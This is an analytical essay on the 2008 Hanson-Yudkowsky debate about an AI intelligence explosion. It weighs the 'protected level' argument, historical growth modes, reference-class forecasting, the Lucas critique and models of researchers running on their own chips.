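Yudkowsky explained the comparison in *The First World Takeover*. Before life, nothing in the universe accumulated improvements. If one star happened to burn longer than others, the next star to form was no more likely to do so. Then a molecule appeared that could copy itself. If such a molecule had a 1 in 10^30 chance of forming by accident and made ten billion copies, the chance of coming across that pattern would rise to 1 in 10^20. He thought it mattered much more that some of the copies contained errors. A few of these altered molecules copied themselves better, and some of their own altered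 copies were better still. This process amounted to a search among designs, which kept what worked and tested similar designs for improvements.

In his view, the amount of living material was only a measure of progress. If someone had replaced several tons of the first replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the total mass of life would have collapsed, but life would have advanced by billions of years of evolution. The lost mass would have returned after a few easy doublings.

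Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this history, only with what Yudkowsky concluded from it. Yudkowsky's comparison has the same weakness as Hanson's. It rests on a single earlier case, chosen because it was enormous. In the later essay, Yudkowsky added a second case, the change from evolved to human design, and then made fun of this way of arguing. He predicted that people would compare AI to the origin of life if one AI pulled far ahead, to farming if the whole economy accelerated, and to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel if nothing happened. He called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason from causes.

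### The protected level

Yudkowsky had set out the causes in June, in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He described the history of life and technology as the work of optimization processes, which find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. If someone reassembled a car's parts at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle. Natural selection and human thought both produce things this unlikely to arise by chance.

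He then separated the process that does the improving from the things it improves. A cat is immensely complicated, but the process that produced it is simple. Organisms mutate, combine their genes and reproduce. Cats do not change how natural selection works, and what a cat learns disappears when it dies. Human brains were the first to both design a wide range of things and pass on what they learned, so each generation could build on the last. People now use science to do better science, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers.

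Yudkowsky called the brain in the history of technology, and natural selection in the history of life, the protected level. Each keeps running in the background while its products become more sophisticated. The products can still improve at an accelerating rate, because one invention makes others possible. He compared this to someone jumping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands without growing stronger legs.

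A few innovations do reach the protected level. Sex changed natural selection itself by combining genes from two parents, and Yudkowsky put cells and DNA in the same group. Writing and science changed how people think, but only slightly compared with what the brain already does. He pointed out that discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not make its first discoverer think according to it. Teaching a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would achieve even less.

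An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no protected level, meaning no part that does the improving without being improved itself. Yudkowsky argued that until now, one could draw a graph of optimization going in and improved products coming out. With self-improving AI, the products are also the optimizer, so the output feeds back into the input. In a later comment he illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer's speed is constant, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially.

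The effect of folding depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose the wheelbarrow starts one metre from the origin and moves at one metre a minute.

| How speed depends on distance | Position after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 11 metres |
| It rises with the square root of the distance | 36 metres |
| It rises in proportion to the distance | 22 kilometres |
| It rises with the square of the distance | No limit: the distance becomes infinite after one minute |

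The first case has no feedback, and the other three all fold the curve in on itself. Yudkowsky expected an AI either to stay too weak to improve itself much or to pass a threshold and take off. Folding does not establish his prediction, because it is consistent with both the 36 metres and the infinite distance. He said these analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

He also used the protected level to criticize Hanson's forecast. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs, each adding five points to people's IQ, he could believe that output would come to double about every seven years, because people would still do the thinking at roughly human speed. He thought Hanson's doubling time of about a month was far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, covering every innovation that might come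 next. That removes the contradiction, but an average over such different possibilities may not describe any of them.

### Hanson's test

Hanson also replied in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, which contains the debate's most direct attempt to check Yudkowsky's theory against history. He read the theory as ranking innovations by how deeply they change the process of improvement.

| Kind of innovation | Examples | What Hanson took the theory to predict |
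|---|---|---|
| A new dominant optimizer | Natural selection, human brains with culture, self-improving AI | The largest increases in growth |
| A change to the protected level | Cells, sex, writing, science | The next largest, but much smaller |
| An ordinary invention that leads to others | Most new organs and tools | Smaller again |

Hanson first tested the ranking against the fossil record. One source listed five dramatic events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion years ago, single cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction among such cells 1.1 billion years ago, and many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five changed the protected level, and none introduced a new optimizer. The beginning of human culture was far less noticeable than any of them. He admitted that the record was poor and concluded only that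 it did not strongly support the ranking.

Hanson thought the human evidence was better. If the theory were right, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, because only humans introduced a new optimizer. But the three speed-ups looked similar in size. Hanson's earlier work on growth modes had found that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The doubling times that Yudkowsky quoted from him give speed-ups of about 150 times for humans, 270 for farming and 57 for industry, which puts humans second, behind farming.

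The ranking also required particular causes, and Hanson disputed both. He allowed that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but said that few people could write and that what they wrote did little for farmers. Writing is even less plausible as a cause than he suggested, because the earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia, dates from the fourth millennium BC, when people in the region had already relied on domesticated cereals for thousands of years. Hanson thought farming more likely began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place.

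Scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without transforming the economy. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists who worked somewhat like scientists, and that such networks could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He agreed that, all else being equal, an innovation that reaches the protected level is probably stronger. But if the link is weak, the ability to rewrite oneself may not have dramatic effects, since a system could have it without the wisdom to use it well.

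The evidence about causes is stronger than the comparison of sizes. The figure of 150 for humans is the doubling time of brain size divided by the doubling time of population. These are different quantities, and comparing others would give a different answer. The population of a given ape species, for example, may not have grown at all over long periods, which would make the human speed-up infinite. The test depends most on this number, because Yudkowsky's ranking depends on where humans fall in it.

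The figure for farming is doubtful too. If the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado were typical, population growth had sped up far more before farming than with it. Yudkowsky's ranking would look much better if modern human minds and language caused that earlier speed-up, but not if a milder climate did. Hanson was right that his data did not show the predicted pattern, but they are too uncertain to rule it out.

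### Growth and the speed of search

Yudkowsky first responded that Hanson had read too much into him. He said farming had not even crossed his mind as a major innovation, which he took as a sign of how differently the two looked at history. In a comment, he described how farming might fit his theory. In his account, people worked out that seeds become plants and told their children. Some regions went from well-fed foragers to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, so more people were thinking, though each may have thought slightly worse. Eventually farmers produced enough surplus for tax collectors to take, which led to governments, cities and specialized professions, and people in the cities invented writing.

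Yudkowsky's original claim was that after a change to the protected level, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up if earlier ones had not caused the speed-ups that we can see.

In November, Yudkowsky replied in *Observing Optimization* that growth in people or grain does not measure how quickly a process finds better designs. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. It will replace the old kind because it gets more food. But if the number of rabbits is fixed, each wolf now needs 10% more of them, so the land supports about 9% fewer wolves. Natural selection has produced a better hunter while the population has fallen. Many human inventions were better weapons, which also did not raise the number of people the land could feed.

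Biologists had had similar trouble with "progress". In the 1960s George Williams questioned whether life's advance could be measured by the complexity of organisms. The liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, passes through a series of different bodies as it moves from water to snail to grass to sheep, so its life cycle is more complex than a frog's. Yudkowsky preferred to ask how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one when conditions change. He expected sex to have shortened that time, but he didn't know whether it should have produced more species or fewer, so he couldn't say how sex should have affected the fossil record.

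This reply refutes the claim that similar growth rates must mean similar changes in how discovery works. For example, even if farming fed a hundred times as many people, Yudkowsky doubted that they made discoveries a hundred times as fast, especially before writing and telephones. In *Life's Story Continues*, he guessed that the speed of genetic evolution rises only with the logarithm of population, up to a maximum. If that also held for ideas, which he did not claim, going from 4 million people to 400 million would speed up discovery by about 30%. Specialization probably mattered more. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he suspected that one person who studies a subject for a lifetime adds more to it than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. He now called farming a watershed because regular trade led to records of debts, which led to writing.

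Hanson asked what other data could test Yudkowsky's concepts if history could not, and said he could not otherwise see how anyone could be so confident in them. Yudkowsky answered that the testing they needed depended on how much weight he put on them. Predicting the doubling time of the next growth mode takes a close fit to data, but answering an easy question, such as whether rabbit fossils should turn up in rocks from before the Cambrian period, does not.

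But his other example of an easy question was whether the optimization curves fall into the "narrow range" that would allow a smooth takeoff. This differs from the question about rabbits because biologists know a great deal about the order in which animals evolved, while nobody in 2008 had measured how strongly an AI's improvements would feed back into its ability to improve. Hanson's demand for data was reasonable on this point, since one can't know that the range is narrow without knowing which curves are possible and how likely each is.

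### How the theory survived the test

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky explained the speed of improvement by three factors: how many good improvements lie nearby, the resources available for the search, and how efficiently the process turns those resources into improvements. Only a change in efficiency clearly alters the optimizer. The first many-celled animals, for example, opened a huge range of new designs but hardly changed natural selection. Yudkowsky therefore conceded that an invention could have an enormous effect without touching the protected level, and he denied that an innovation's impact is proportional to how deep a level it changes. He also found some cases hard to classify. It seemed to him a matter of taste whether cells had changed the protected level, and when he came to DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

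Hanson largely agreed with Yudkowsky that an innovation's effect depends on much more than its level, but this point weakens Yudkowsky's argument more than Hanson's. With three factors that he can't measure separately, Yudkowsky can explain both a large speed-up that didn't change the protected level and a change to the protected level that had no visible effect. His theory is flexible enough to fit almost any history, so historical evidence can't do much to support it. He acknowledged this when he described his thesis as closer to "if this is the picture without recursion, just imagine" what recursion would add.

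Yudkowsky did have a reason for expecting the record to be uninformative. Evolution can't plan, so a change that would speed up later evolution disappears unless it also gives the organisms that carry it an advantage within a couple of generations. He thought that any creative biologist could come up with five ways for evolution to have improved itself that it never used. If he was right, changes to the protected level are rare in the past because nothing was looking for them, and a designer who was looking might find many. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from their rarity that such changes are weak or difficult, but it gives no estimate of how strong they would be.

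Yudkowsky illustrated the limits of the record in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who have seen evolution but never an intelligent being. One, the believer, thinks the new creatures with language might design things a thousand times faster than evolution does. The other, the sceptic, finds this absurd, since animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. Even the believer's boldest guess is that brains a billion years in the future will design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years. The record would indeed have been a very poor guide to what humans would do. But Yudkowsky chose a case in which the believer was right, and the sceptic's arguments would have been correct about most of the novelties that life had produced until then. The dialogue shows that it is unsafe to treat the record as an upper limit, but it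 doesn't show how often predictions like the believer's come true.

Part of the dispute came from two meanings of "meta". Yudkowsky used the word for changes to the thing that does the searching. Hanson used it for any innovation that raises the rate at which other innovations accumulate, so farming and industry qualify whatever caused them. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a later post by Hanson, lists four such events: natural selection, culture, farming and industry. Natural selection replaces the animal brains of his earlier list, and it raised the rate of innovation "from basically zero to a positive rate". This brings his list closer to Yudkowsky's and weakens the claim that the events were of similar size, because no finite number describes a speed-up from zero. A forecaster who uses the new list can still say that farming and industry made growth perhaps 270 and 57 times as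 fast, but natural selection gives no reason to think that the next speed-up must fall in that range.

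## Why a growth trend may fail when its causes change

In *The Weak Inside View*, a November 2008 post, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could project a growth trend past a change in whatever produces the growth. A better list of past transitions would therefore not have satisfied him. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that his theory ought to produce numbers, and explained why he thought it couldn't.

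### Three kinds of problem

In Yudkowsky's view, the right way to forecast something depends on how well people understand its causes. Engineers can plot a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they can predict each part of the problem precisely. He called this kind of forecasting the strong inside view. The outside view works better for routine projects such as the students' essays, where many past cases share the same causes.

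When a problem is new because its causes have changed, nobody can calculate the answer, and people who try the outside view end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For such problems, Yudkowsky recommended a weak inside view, which means working out what the causes would do and drawing only loose conclusions, and only when the considerations clearly favor one side. He thought he could say "things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should be cut in half.

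His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months to two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the curve to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people, because human engineers produce the trend, and its pace presumably depends on how fast they think. Data from their work don't show what different engineers would achieve.

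He also asked why the transitions between Hanson's growth modes happen, why they have been similar, and whether the same causes are still at work. A forecaster who can't answer these questions may still extend the trend, but shouldn't be surprised when it fails. House prices had risen for years and then fallen, even without a great change in what drives them.

Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series didn't continue. Hanson said only one or two bits, meaning he put the chance that it would fail at a quarter to a half.

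The weak inside view had its own problem, the lack of a track record. Yudkowsky wondered how often loose causal reasoning had predicted better than extending the trend when the two disagreed, and admitted he found it hard to think of a historical case.

### The Lucas critique

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a roughly similar case from economics, the Phillips curve. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could reduce one by accepting more of the other. But the data came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

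A simple formula shows what went wrong. Suppose that

unemployment = 6% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

If everyone expects 2% inflation and it turns out to be 4%, employers can charge higher prices while paying the wages they agreed earlier, so they hire more people and unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. In the next round of wage bargaining, workers allow for 4% inflation. If inflation stays at 4%, unemployment then returns to 6%, and keeping unemployment at 5% requires inflation of 6%, then 8%. A plot of inflation and unemployment from the early years would have shown a stable trade-off, because expectations had hardly moved.

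In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology they have. These are called microfoundations. The Phillips curve failed because it left out expectations, which the policy changed.

In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps reasoned from people's expectations that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. Their causal argument correctly predicted the direction of the change, which the well-measured curve did not. However, this is only one case, and economists remember it because the prediction succeeded. Economists also had long experience of how people bargain over wages, whereas nobody in 2013 had any experience of machines that redesign themselves.

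### Moore's law with researchers on the chips

Yudkowsky's equivalent of expectations was the speed at which researchers think. He recalled meeting the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph of Moore's law continued smoothly from the point where $1,000 buys a computer as powerful as a human brain to the point where it buys one a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether the trend would stay the same once computers that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied that they would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky later stressed that Kurzweil had answered on the spot and might have changed his mind since.

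To show why the answer seemed wrong to him, Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in about 21 hours they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death. He thought it would be odd if such minds still needed a year and a half to design the next chip.

Past data fit two descriptions of Moore's law equally well. Chip speed might double every 18 months of calendar time, or every 18 months of researchers' thinking time. The two have always been the same because people think at a steady speed. They would differ only if the researchers were programs running on the chips they design, as emulated human brains would be.

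On the second description, the researchers take 18 months to double chip speed. They then run twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 months on the calendar, and the ones after that take 4.5. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

and by then the number of doublings is infinite. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, contains the same argument as an equation. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the amount of time the researchers have experienced. In our world *y* equals *t*, and chip speed grows as e^*t*. If the researchers run on the chips, their own time passes at the speed of the chips, so

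*y*′ = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *C* is a constant. Chip speed is then 1/(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. With an 18-month doubling time this happens after about 26 months rather than 36, because in the equation the researchers move to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling.

Chip designers already use computers, so Moore's law already involves some feedback, but the feedback would be much stronger if the designers were programs running on the chips. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers in 2008 sealed computers from 2018, or making them use machines from 1998. He guessed that the doubling time would have changed by about a month either way, though he admitted that he didn't work at Intel and couldn't be sure. But if the designers ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast.

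Bottlenecks shrink in the same way. Yudkowsky considered a case where chips were due to stop improving between 2020 and 2030. If the researchers had started running on their own chips in 2008, the chips would have doubled in speed eight times before the stall. The researchers would then have been working 256 times as fast, and the ten-year stall would have lasted two weeks.

Yudkowsky insisted that none of this was a forecast, and said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". It requires robots, sensors and factories to speed up along with the researchers, and physics limits how much computing anyone can do in a finite time. It also makes minds faster but not better, leaving out the improvement he considered most important. In 2013 he still doubted that the curve would be even roughly hyperbolic, but believed that it contained "an important hint" that research ought to go much faster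 if researchers can use its results to speed themselves up.

### How much the result depends on difficulty

That hint depends on how hard each doubling is. The 36-month total holds only if every doubling needs as much of the researchers' time as the one before. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs more, assuming the number of researchers stays fixed and their thinking is the only bottleneck.

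| Researchers' time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Calendar months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | All doublings finish within 3 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | All doublings finish within 6 years |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Moore's law continues as before |
| 2.5 times as much | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | Progress slows down |

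Kurzweil's answer amounts to the third row, in which chips get harder to improve exactly as fast as the researchers speed up. Yudkowsky saw no reason why difficulty should rise at exactly that rate just as AIs took over the research. The first row isn't quite right either. Yudkowsky noted that Intel had put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of chips, although computing power had doubled faster than the investment. If we treat investment as thinking time, the multiplier is between one and two. For example, if investment doubled every three years while chip speed doubled every 18 months, each doubling needed about 1.4 times as much effort as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over five years.

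This supports Yudkowsky more than it supports Kurzweil, since chips would keep improving faster and faster. But much of Intel's investment went into factories, which don't run faster when their designers think faster. If building a plant takes two years however fast they think, the intervals between improvements will stop shrinking long before they reach days.

### Disputes over reference classes

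Kurzweil, Hanson and Yudkowsky all tried to forecast the same event, but each saw a different set of precedents. Kurzweil thought the obvious reference class was Moore's law, while Hanson thought it was the transitions that had sped up growth. A commenter quoted in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* grouped the idea of such an event with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had a success rate of 0%.

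Yudkowsky took this variety as evidence that the new event was probably too different from all the proposed classes of past cases to be forecast from any of them. Nobody argues about which past cases to use when forecasting next year's Christmas shopping. He granted that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, but he thought they could then examine the proposed causes one at a time, asking how simple each was and checking it against evidence. He didn't know what two people should do once each had presented an outside view that the other was simply supposed to accept.

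*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that anyone who thinks hard enough can find a plausible reference class for any conclusion. People can avoid this problem only by agreeing on the class in advance, as they can when they estimate the cost of public works. Hanson and Yudkowsky had no such agreement, and it is hard to see how they could have reached one, since each already knew which conclusion the other's class supported.

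These reference classes are not equally good, however. Any event that has never happened before belongs to some class with a success rate of zero, so a rate of zero doesn't show whether a prediction is wrong or just early. Moore's law covers one technology, developed by one kind of researcher. Hanson's class has very few members, but they are changes in the growth of the whole economy, which is what he was forecasting.

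### Hanson's case for tested ideas

Hanson distrusted Yudkowsky's alternative more. Yudkowsky wanted to replace visible trends with hidden quantities such as the difficulty of the next improvement, and Hanson thought such ideas "way too easy" to invent. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post from 3 December 2008, he argued that we should reason about remote things using ideas that have already worked on things nearby. He compared the hidden quantities to a new kind of matter proposed to explain the vast empty regions of the universe. Before believing in it, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby. Likewise, he thought companies that want to use betting markets to forecast the distant future should first test them on questions that many people forecast and that are soon answered.

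Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, if the forecaster could use only ideas tested before there were any humans. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. His rule protects us against bad new ideas, but following it also means missing some events that only a new idea could have predicted.

The next day Yudkowsky replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He didn't object to testing ideas on nearby cases, but argued that such a test may confirm much less than it seems to. His example was an economic growth model in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. With 100 ideas, there are 161,700 ways of choosing three to combine. In the model, there are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so growth depends on the number of people exploring them. If the model fits the data,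 that supports only the claim that ideas are more plentiful than people to develop them. It doesn't support the story about combinations, because any other story with plenty of ideas would fit equally well.

This also applies to Hanson's growth modes. A series of modes can fit past output without showing why one gave way to the next, and whether another will follow depends on that reason. It applies at least as much to Yudkowsky's difficulty curve, which nobody can observe directly. The record of chip speeds is consistent with every row of the table above if we can assume any amount of research effort for each doubling.

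Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky's calculation proved little because it left out what even the simplest growth models include. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* he imagined a company that models demand for its product in many different ways. In nearly all the models, demand grows either very slowly or so fast that the company makes billions, and the company cites the fast ones when it asks an investor for a million dollars. The investor should refuse, because very few such investments have ever paid billions. By the same logic, if half the rows in a table end in an explosion, that doesn't make the chance of an explosion 50%. Yudkowsky replied that a few companies do grow like that, and that most AIs would not.

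### What a model leaves out

Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers was open to the same complaint. Yudkowsky read it during the debate and found that computers got cheaper at a rate set outside the model, and that no minds were faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson would call it untested. Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest standard models, in which a single number represents all labour, including both the number of workers and how fast each one thinks.

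Yudkowsky thought this hid the important difference. A hundred times as much computing power could run a hundred times as many researchers, or the same researchers a hundred times as fast. A sensible owner would choose whichever mixture worked best, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speed alone. Hanson accepted that it would be reasonable for a model to treat speed as a separate factor in research.

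By 2013 Yudkowsky was arguing that Hanson's scenario, in which computing power goes into more copies of human minds, implied that faster, larger or better-designed minds would add little. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving such effects out of a formal model didn't mean he thought them negligible, since models usually have to omit important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that these omissions all pushed the result in the same direction, so Hanson's estimates would be too low.

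Hanson's defence is right about models in general, but it weakens his forecast. If a model leaves out factors that its author thinks might be large, its doubling time applies to a simplified economy, and anyone who uses it as a prediction has to say how far the missing factors could change it. Yudkowsky is also right that leaving out the factors he named biases the model, since an owner who gains extra options can ignore the ones that don't help. But his own calculation about chips leaves out slow factories and rising difficulty, which would slow growth.

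### A direction or a number

Neither Yudkowsky's 36 months nor Hanson's doubling time of a week to a month is a reliable forecast. Yudkowsky never offered his number as a forecast, and Hanson's relies on a series that he thought might well break.

Predictions about direction are more reliable, though some need more support than others. In every row of the table, researchers who run on their own chips finish each doubling sooner than the same people would at ordinary human speed. The weak inside view can support this kind of claim, and Hanson's history supports it too, since he also expected machine minds to speed up growth. Continued acceleration is a stronger claim, which holds only if the multiplier is less than two. Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or days is stronger still. He called it qualitative, but it is a claim about size, and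 supporting it requires at least a rough estimate of how large the returns are and how long each cycle takes.

The Lucas critique also weakens Hanson's series less than Moore's law, because Hanson's series covers shifts from one way of making progress to another, while Moore's law is a trend within a single one. The series has therefore already held through some large changes in causes, although Yudkowsky would answer that human brains stayed the same through farming and industry.

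In England, wages tended to fall as population rose, but this link broke down after 1600. Someone who understood that crowding lowered wages because land was scarce, and who noticed coal replacing firewood, could have predicted that the link would weaken, but not how much richer England would become or when.

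## Fixed human brains and what past growth says about returns to intelligence

People with much the same brains produced all the economic growth on record. In 2013 Yudkowsky concluded that past growth should therefore understate what a self-improving AI could do. He called the brain the protected level of economic history because people could reinvest the gains from farming, science and computers in more of the same, but could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could make all three kinds of improvement, so he expected its growth curves to be "sharply above human growth curves".

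This argument combines a historical claim, that brains stayed the same, with an inference that better brains would have made growth much faster. Geneticists can test the historical claim, but the inference needs other support because it concerns something that never happened.

### How constant the brain was

Yudkowsky knew of theories that people had gone on evolving since farming began, but thought that none of the proposed changes came close to changing the basic design of the brain. In one of these theories, published in 2007, the economic historian Gregory Clark used records of British merchants and shopkeepers to suggest that more conscientious people did better in business and had more children. If conscientiousness is partly hereditary, natural selection would have helped to prepare Britain for the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky called this a small caveat to the obvious explanation,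 that people had had time to build one discovery on another. Also in 2007, John Hawks and colleagues reported molecular evidence that the rate of human genetic change had risen as much as a hundredfold since the start of agriculture. The claim shocked Yudkowsky, but he noted that much of the change may have involved digesting milk and wheat, or skin colour at different latitudes.

A simple calculation supports him on the brain's design. A new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*population*)/*s* generations to spread to everyone. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, or about 19,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, which is roughly twice as long as people have farmed. A redesigned brain would need many such mutations, some of them useful only after others had spread, so one is unlikely to have appeared since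 the last Ice Age.

But selection can also work on differences that already exist in a population, which can be much quicker. The change per generation is then roughly the heritable share of a trait multiplied by how far parents exceed the average of their generation. Suppose a trait is half heritable and parents, weighted by their number of children, are 0.02 standard deviations above average. The trait then rises by 0.01 standard deviations a generation, or 0.1 over the ten generations from 1600 to 1850, which is hardly noticeable. Over the 400 generations since farming began, it rises by four standard deviations, which would put the average person at the end above almost everyone at the start. Selection is unlikely to have favored the same direction for so long, but the fixed-brain claim is still much safer for the industrial transition than for the whole period since the first farmers.

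The claim also depends on what counts as part of the mind. A well-fed engineer who can read thinks better than the same person would if hungry and illiterate. Yudkowsky treated such gains as small in 2008, but someone who gives more weight to literacy and nutrition would say that human thought has improved a good deal since 1700.

### What the record can identify

A simple equation from the economics of innovation shows what follows if brains did stay the same. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, *g* its growth rate, *N* the number of researchers and *q* the quality of each researcher's mind. Then

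*g* = *d* × *f*(*q*) × *N*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much adding researchers helps, and is below one if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. The function *f* describes the effect of better minds, and *d* stands for everything else, such as institutions and equipment.

We can estimate *a* and *b* from figures for *N*, *A* and *g* in several periods, as long as *N* and *A* did not always move together. If growth is steady, the figures give only the ratio *a*/*b*, which equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of researchers. But if *q* never changed, *f*(*q*) was a constant multiplying *d*, so historical data cannot separate *f*(*q*) from *d* or show what *f* would be for a different *q*.

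In the table, *a* and *b* are both one, human minds have a *q* of one, and growth starts at 1%. One version of *f* is nearly flat and the other is steep.

| Period | *N* | *A* | *q* | Growth if *f* = *q*^0.1 | Growth if *f* = *q*^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Middle | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Late | 60 | 20 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| Future, with better minds | 60 | 20 | 2 | 3.2% | 24% |

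Both versions fit the past perfectly. They differ only in the last row, where ideas double in about 22 years in one and about three years in the other.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that past growth sets no upper limit on what better minds could achieve. But this doesn't show that they would achieve much more, because a flat *f* fits past growth equally well. If better minds are no worse at research, and nothing else gets in their way, past growth is a floor on what they would achieve. To show that they would achieve results "sharply above" that floor, he needs evidence about *f* from outside economic history.

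### Copies and faster minds

Past growth may still be a better guide than the table implies, because much of what AI adds to research could be equivalent to adding more human researchers. A thousand copies of a program that works like a good engineer are close to a thousand more engineers. They raise *N*, which has varied enormously in the past. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In the equation, that means *b* is greater than zero, and extra copies would run into the same rising difficulty as extra people.

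Past growth also provides partial evidence about faster minds. If every researcher thinks *s* times as fast and never has to wait for anything, each calendar year contains *s* years of ordinary research, so growth per calendar year is *s* times as high. Making researchers ten times as fast therefore makes growth ten times as fast, while having ten times as many researchers makes it only 3.2 times as fast if *a* is 0.5. Whenever researchers duplicate each other's work, speeding them up raises growth more than increasing their number by the same factor. We can work this out from past growth without knowing *f*.

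The condition about waiting matters a great deal. Yudkowsky pointed out that twice as many Intel researchers don't produce new chips twice as fast, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast might still have to wait for telescope time. He judged whether thinking speed limits a field by how fully the field uses its equipment. Most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that equipment is not their main constraint, while astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments. AI research may be more like astronomy, with computing power in place of telescopes. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

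Extra AI researchers might also help more than extra people have. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet match against the rest of the world, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine badly, since people cannot copy skills to one another as programs could. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's discussion, and accepted that this substantially weakened the example.

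He also thought that science gained "ludicrously" little from its growing number of scientists. He judged that the world changed about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, although the later period had many more scientists. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a great distance. Even if he was right, the implications for AI depend on the cause. If problems had become harder, AI researchers would face the same problems. If the extra scientists mostly duplicated each other's work, copies of one AI might duplicate even more, unless they coordinated better. AIs could largely escape the problem only if the fault lay with funding bodies and academic careers, as he suspected. All three causes would produce the same slowdown in results per scientist, so we can't identify the cause from the slowdown alone.

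### Evidence from the evolution of the brain

Brains did change before recorded history, and Yudkowsky looked to that period for evidence about *f*. By his rough dates, about 3.2 million years separated *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years separated *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement to the brain had been ten times as hard as the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. Natural selection had no foresight and did not become cleverer as it improved brains. If it could still find large gains at a steady pace, he argued, minds that grew better at improving themselves should find them faster and faster.

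He raised the objection that three named fossils are arbitrary markers, and nobody knows whether equal amounts of improvement lay between them. He replied that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admitted this was hard to quantify.

A more serious problem is that elapsed time doesn't measure effort. As hominids came to compete more through intelligence, selection probably acted more strongly on brains and less on everything else. If brains received a thousand times as much selection in the later period, a steady pace of improvement would mean that improvements had become much harder. Knowing the pace without the amount of selection is like knowing *g* without knowing *N*.

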